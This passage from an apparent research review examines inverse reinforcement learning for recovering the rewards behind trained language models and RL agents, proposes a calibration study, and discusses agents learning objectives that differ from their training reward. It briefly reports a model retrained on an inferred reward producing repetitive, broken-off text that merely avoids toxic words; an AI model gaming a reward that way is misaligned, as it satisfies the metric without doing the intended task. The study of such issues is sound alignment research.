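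Bou and colleagues divided the data into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. They interpret the narrowing of the posterior as a reduction in ambiguity. For one model, the logarithm of the posterior's volume was −196 after a single round of inference and −897 after sequential inference, though accuracy was similar. But exact Bayesian inference gives the same posterior whether the data arrive together or in batches, so if both procedures used the same pairs, the difference in volume comes from the approximation rather than the evidence. A narrow posterior over linear rewards also does not rule out rewards of another form.

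The retraining experiment is more informative. Training the original model on the reward inferred in the first round taught it to write repetitive, broken-off text that avoided toxic words. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the known reward did.

Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, give more weight to pairs that the inferred reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. They prove that requiring a minimum difference in score for these pairs leaves fewer possible rewards. However, if a linear reward already ranks all the pairs correctly, scaling up its weights enough also satisfies this requirement. Unless the weights are limited in size, the requirement therefore mostly rules out scaled-down copies of rewards that remain possible. They also report that retraining on their rewards reduces toxicity more than retraining on standard IRL rewards,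 which is better evidence for the method than the theorem.

The most thorough comparison with known rewards is by Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*. Their method compares a trained model π_E with the original model π₀. If training maximizes a reward and penalizes departures from π₀ with strength β, then the reward for response y to prompt x is

R(x, y) = β log [π_E(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + C(x),

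where C(x) can be any function of the prompt. With β = 0.1, a response that training makes three times as probable has a reward 0.11 higher than one whose probability stays the same. Like λ log π, this reward fits any change in the model's probabilities, including one that resulted from an accident of training.

To avoid computing these probabilities, Beigi and colleagues trained a network to pick out the trained model's response when shown it alongside four from the original model, and used the network's scores as the inferred reward. In tests with five known reward models, the rank correlation between the inferred and known rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89, and the two agreed on 84% to 88% of pairs. They then trained new models on the inferred rewards. In 46% to 49% of direct comparisons, GPT-4 judged the new models' responses better than those of the models they were meant to reproduce.

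This is good evidence that IRL can recover much of the reward behind a known training process, but it does not show that the model represents or pursues this reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model, reproduced the original behaviour slightly better, with a win rate of 49.6% compared with 48.1%.

| Work | Reward depends on | Form of the reward | Comparison with the known objective |
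|---|---|---|---|
| Joselowitz and colleagues | Response | Linear | 84% and 89% of test sentences classified correctly |
| Bou and colleagues | Response | Linear | About 73% agreement on helpfulness |
| Patel and colleagues | Response | Linear, with a correction for difficult pairs | Toxicity after retraining close to that with the known reward |
| Beigi and colleagues | Prompt and response | Neural network | Rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 |

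All four experiments score each response as a whole. Joselowitz and colleagues define a state for each partial text but still fit the reward to complete outputs. These experiments therefore cannot show whether the reward of a model that acts over many steps depends on the current state of its files or on how the files reached that state.

No published study appears to have fitted both a Markovian and a history-dependent reward to the same trained agent and compared how well they predict its behaviour. Topper et al. and *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* used computed policies rather than trained networks.

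### A calibration study

Experimenters could measure how reliable such a comparison is by training many agents on known rewards. Half would have a Markovian reward and half a history-dependent one. The experimenters would also vary whether the agents have memory, how much of the state they can see and how much of it the observer records. Several of the resulting combinations should produce misleading behaviour:

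| Training reward | Agent's memory | Information available | Likely behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markovian | None | Agent and observer see the full state | Choices depend only on the state |
| Markovian | Yes | Agent and observer see the full state | Possible habits from training |
| Markovian | Yes | Agent sees only part of the state | Choices depend on what the agent has learned about the rest |
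| Markovian | None | Agent sees more than the observer records | Apparent dependence on history, as with the robot arm |
| History-dependent | Yes | Agent and observer see the full state | Choices depend on progress in the task |
| History-dependent | None | Agent and observer see the full state | Agent can't act on its progress and appears to have a Markovian reward |

The study should also include agents with no reward of their own, such as networks trained to copy another agent. No observer could distinguish a perfect copy from the original without changing the environment, so the study should accept "undetermined" as an answer.

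The analysts would receive the trajectories and a description of the environment, but not the rewards or the design of the agents. They would have to choose the labels, the maximum number of nodes and the penalty for complexity before seeing the data, so that they couldn't keep changing these choices until they found the result they expected. They would fit Markovian and non-Markovian rewards, as well as a policy without a reward, then predict how each agent would behave in a modified environment.

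The scoring has to allow for rewards that no observer could tell apart. An inferred reward should count as correct if it is policy-equivalent to the training reward. A training reward should count as history-dependent only if no Markovian reward on the recorded state predicts the same behaviour. Without these rules, adding a shaping reward could change which answer is scored as correct without changing the optimal policy.

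Separate error rates for each combination in the table would be the most useful results. An average could hide the fact that a method almost never errs when agents see the full state but often errs when they don't. The rates should also come with margins of error. A method that made no mistakes on 60 agents could still have a true error rate as high as 5%, using the usual 95% confidence limit.

How much to trust a positive result depends on the method's error rates and on how common history-dependent rewards are among the agents tested. Suppose a method detects 80% of history-dependent rewards and wrongly reports one for 10% of agents with Markovian rewards. A positive result is then correct 89% of the time if half of the agents have history-dependent rewards, but only 47% of the time if one in ten does.

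A version for coding agents could use two rewards, one for passing the tests and one for passing them only if the agent opened the instructions file before its first edit. Experimenters can vary a language model's memory by giving it either the full transcript or only the current files. They could also put the instructions in the prompt, so that the file adds no new information. An agent rewarded only for passing the tests would then gain nothing by opening the file, although it might still do so out of habit.

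### Why the training reward is an imperfect answer key

A study of this kind could still mark a correct inference as wrong, because an agent may not learn the objective its training reward expresses. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) measured how training affects what agents pursue in new situations. They used PPO to train agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, and trained some of them in a second stage with a different object. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair.

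The training reward didn't specify what the agents should do in most of these mazes, but their choices were fairly consistent. For each of 108 agents, Brown and Young gave every object a score and predicted that the agent would more often choose the object with the higher score. These predictions were correct for 89.7% of the object pairs not used to fit the scores.

The preferences also differed systematically from the training rewards. Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour, although the reward didn't favour either. Agents trained in two stages often kept a preference for features of the first object, even if the second object didn't share them. An observer who inferred such a preference would be right about the agent but would be scored as wrong if the answer key contained only the latest reward.

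All the rewards in these experiments were Markovian, so the experiments don't show how often agents learn an objective of the wrong kind. This could happen if, for example, the coffee machine had a lamp that went out whenever the agent took a cup, and the agent could see the lamp from everywhere. The agent could then learn to go to the office when the lamp was off and to the coffee machine when it was on. The training reward would depend on whether the agent had fetched coffee, but the agent might have learned an objective that depended only on its location and the lamp. If the bulb then failed, the agent would go to the office without coffee.

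The opposite error is also possible. An agent trained with a Markovian reward for reaching the office might always have passed the coffee machine because it was on the only route. If the agent kept going there first after a shortcut opened, its behaviour would look history-dependent even though its training reward was Markovian.

Experimenters could begin with agents whose policies they compute directly from a known reward. They then know which reward the method should recover, so any errors come from the inference. If the error rate is 5% for these agents and 20% for trained ones, the difference must come from training, either because the trained agents learned other objectives or because they pursue the intended ones imperfectly.

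Behaviour in new environments can help distinguish these two explanations. Brown and Young's model, which predicts an agent's preferences from its training history, could help experimenters choose environments where the training reward and the likely learned objective lead to different actions. If the inferred reward predicts the agent's choices there better than the training reward does, the two rewards more likely differ because the agent didn't learn the training reward than because the inference failed. If neither reward predicts its choices well, the agent may lack a stable objective or may not understand the new environment.
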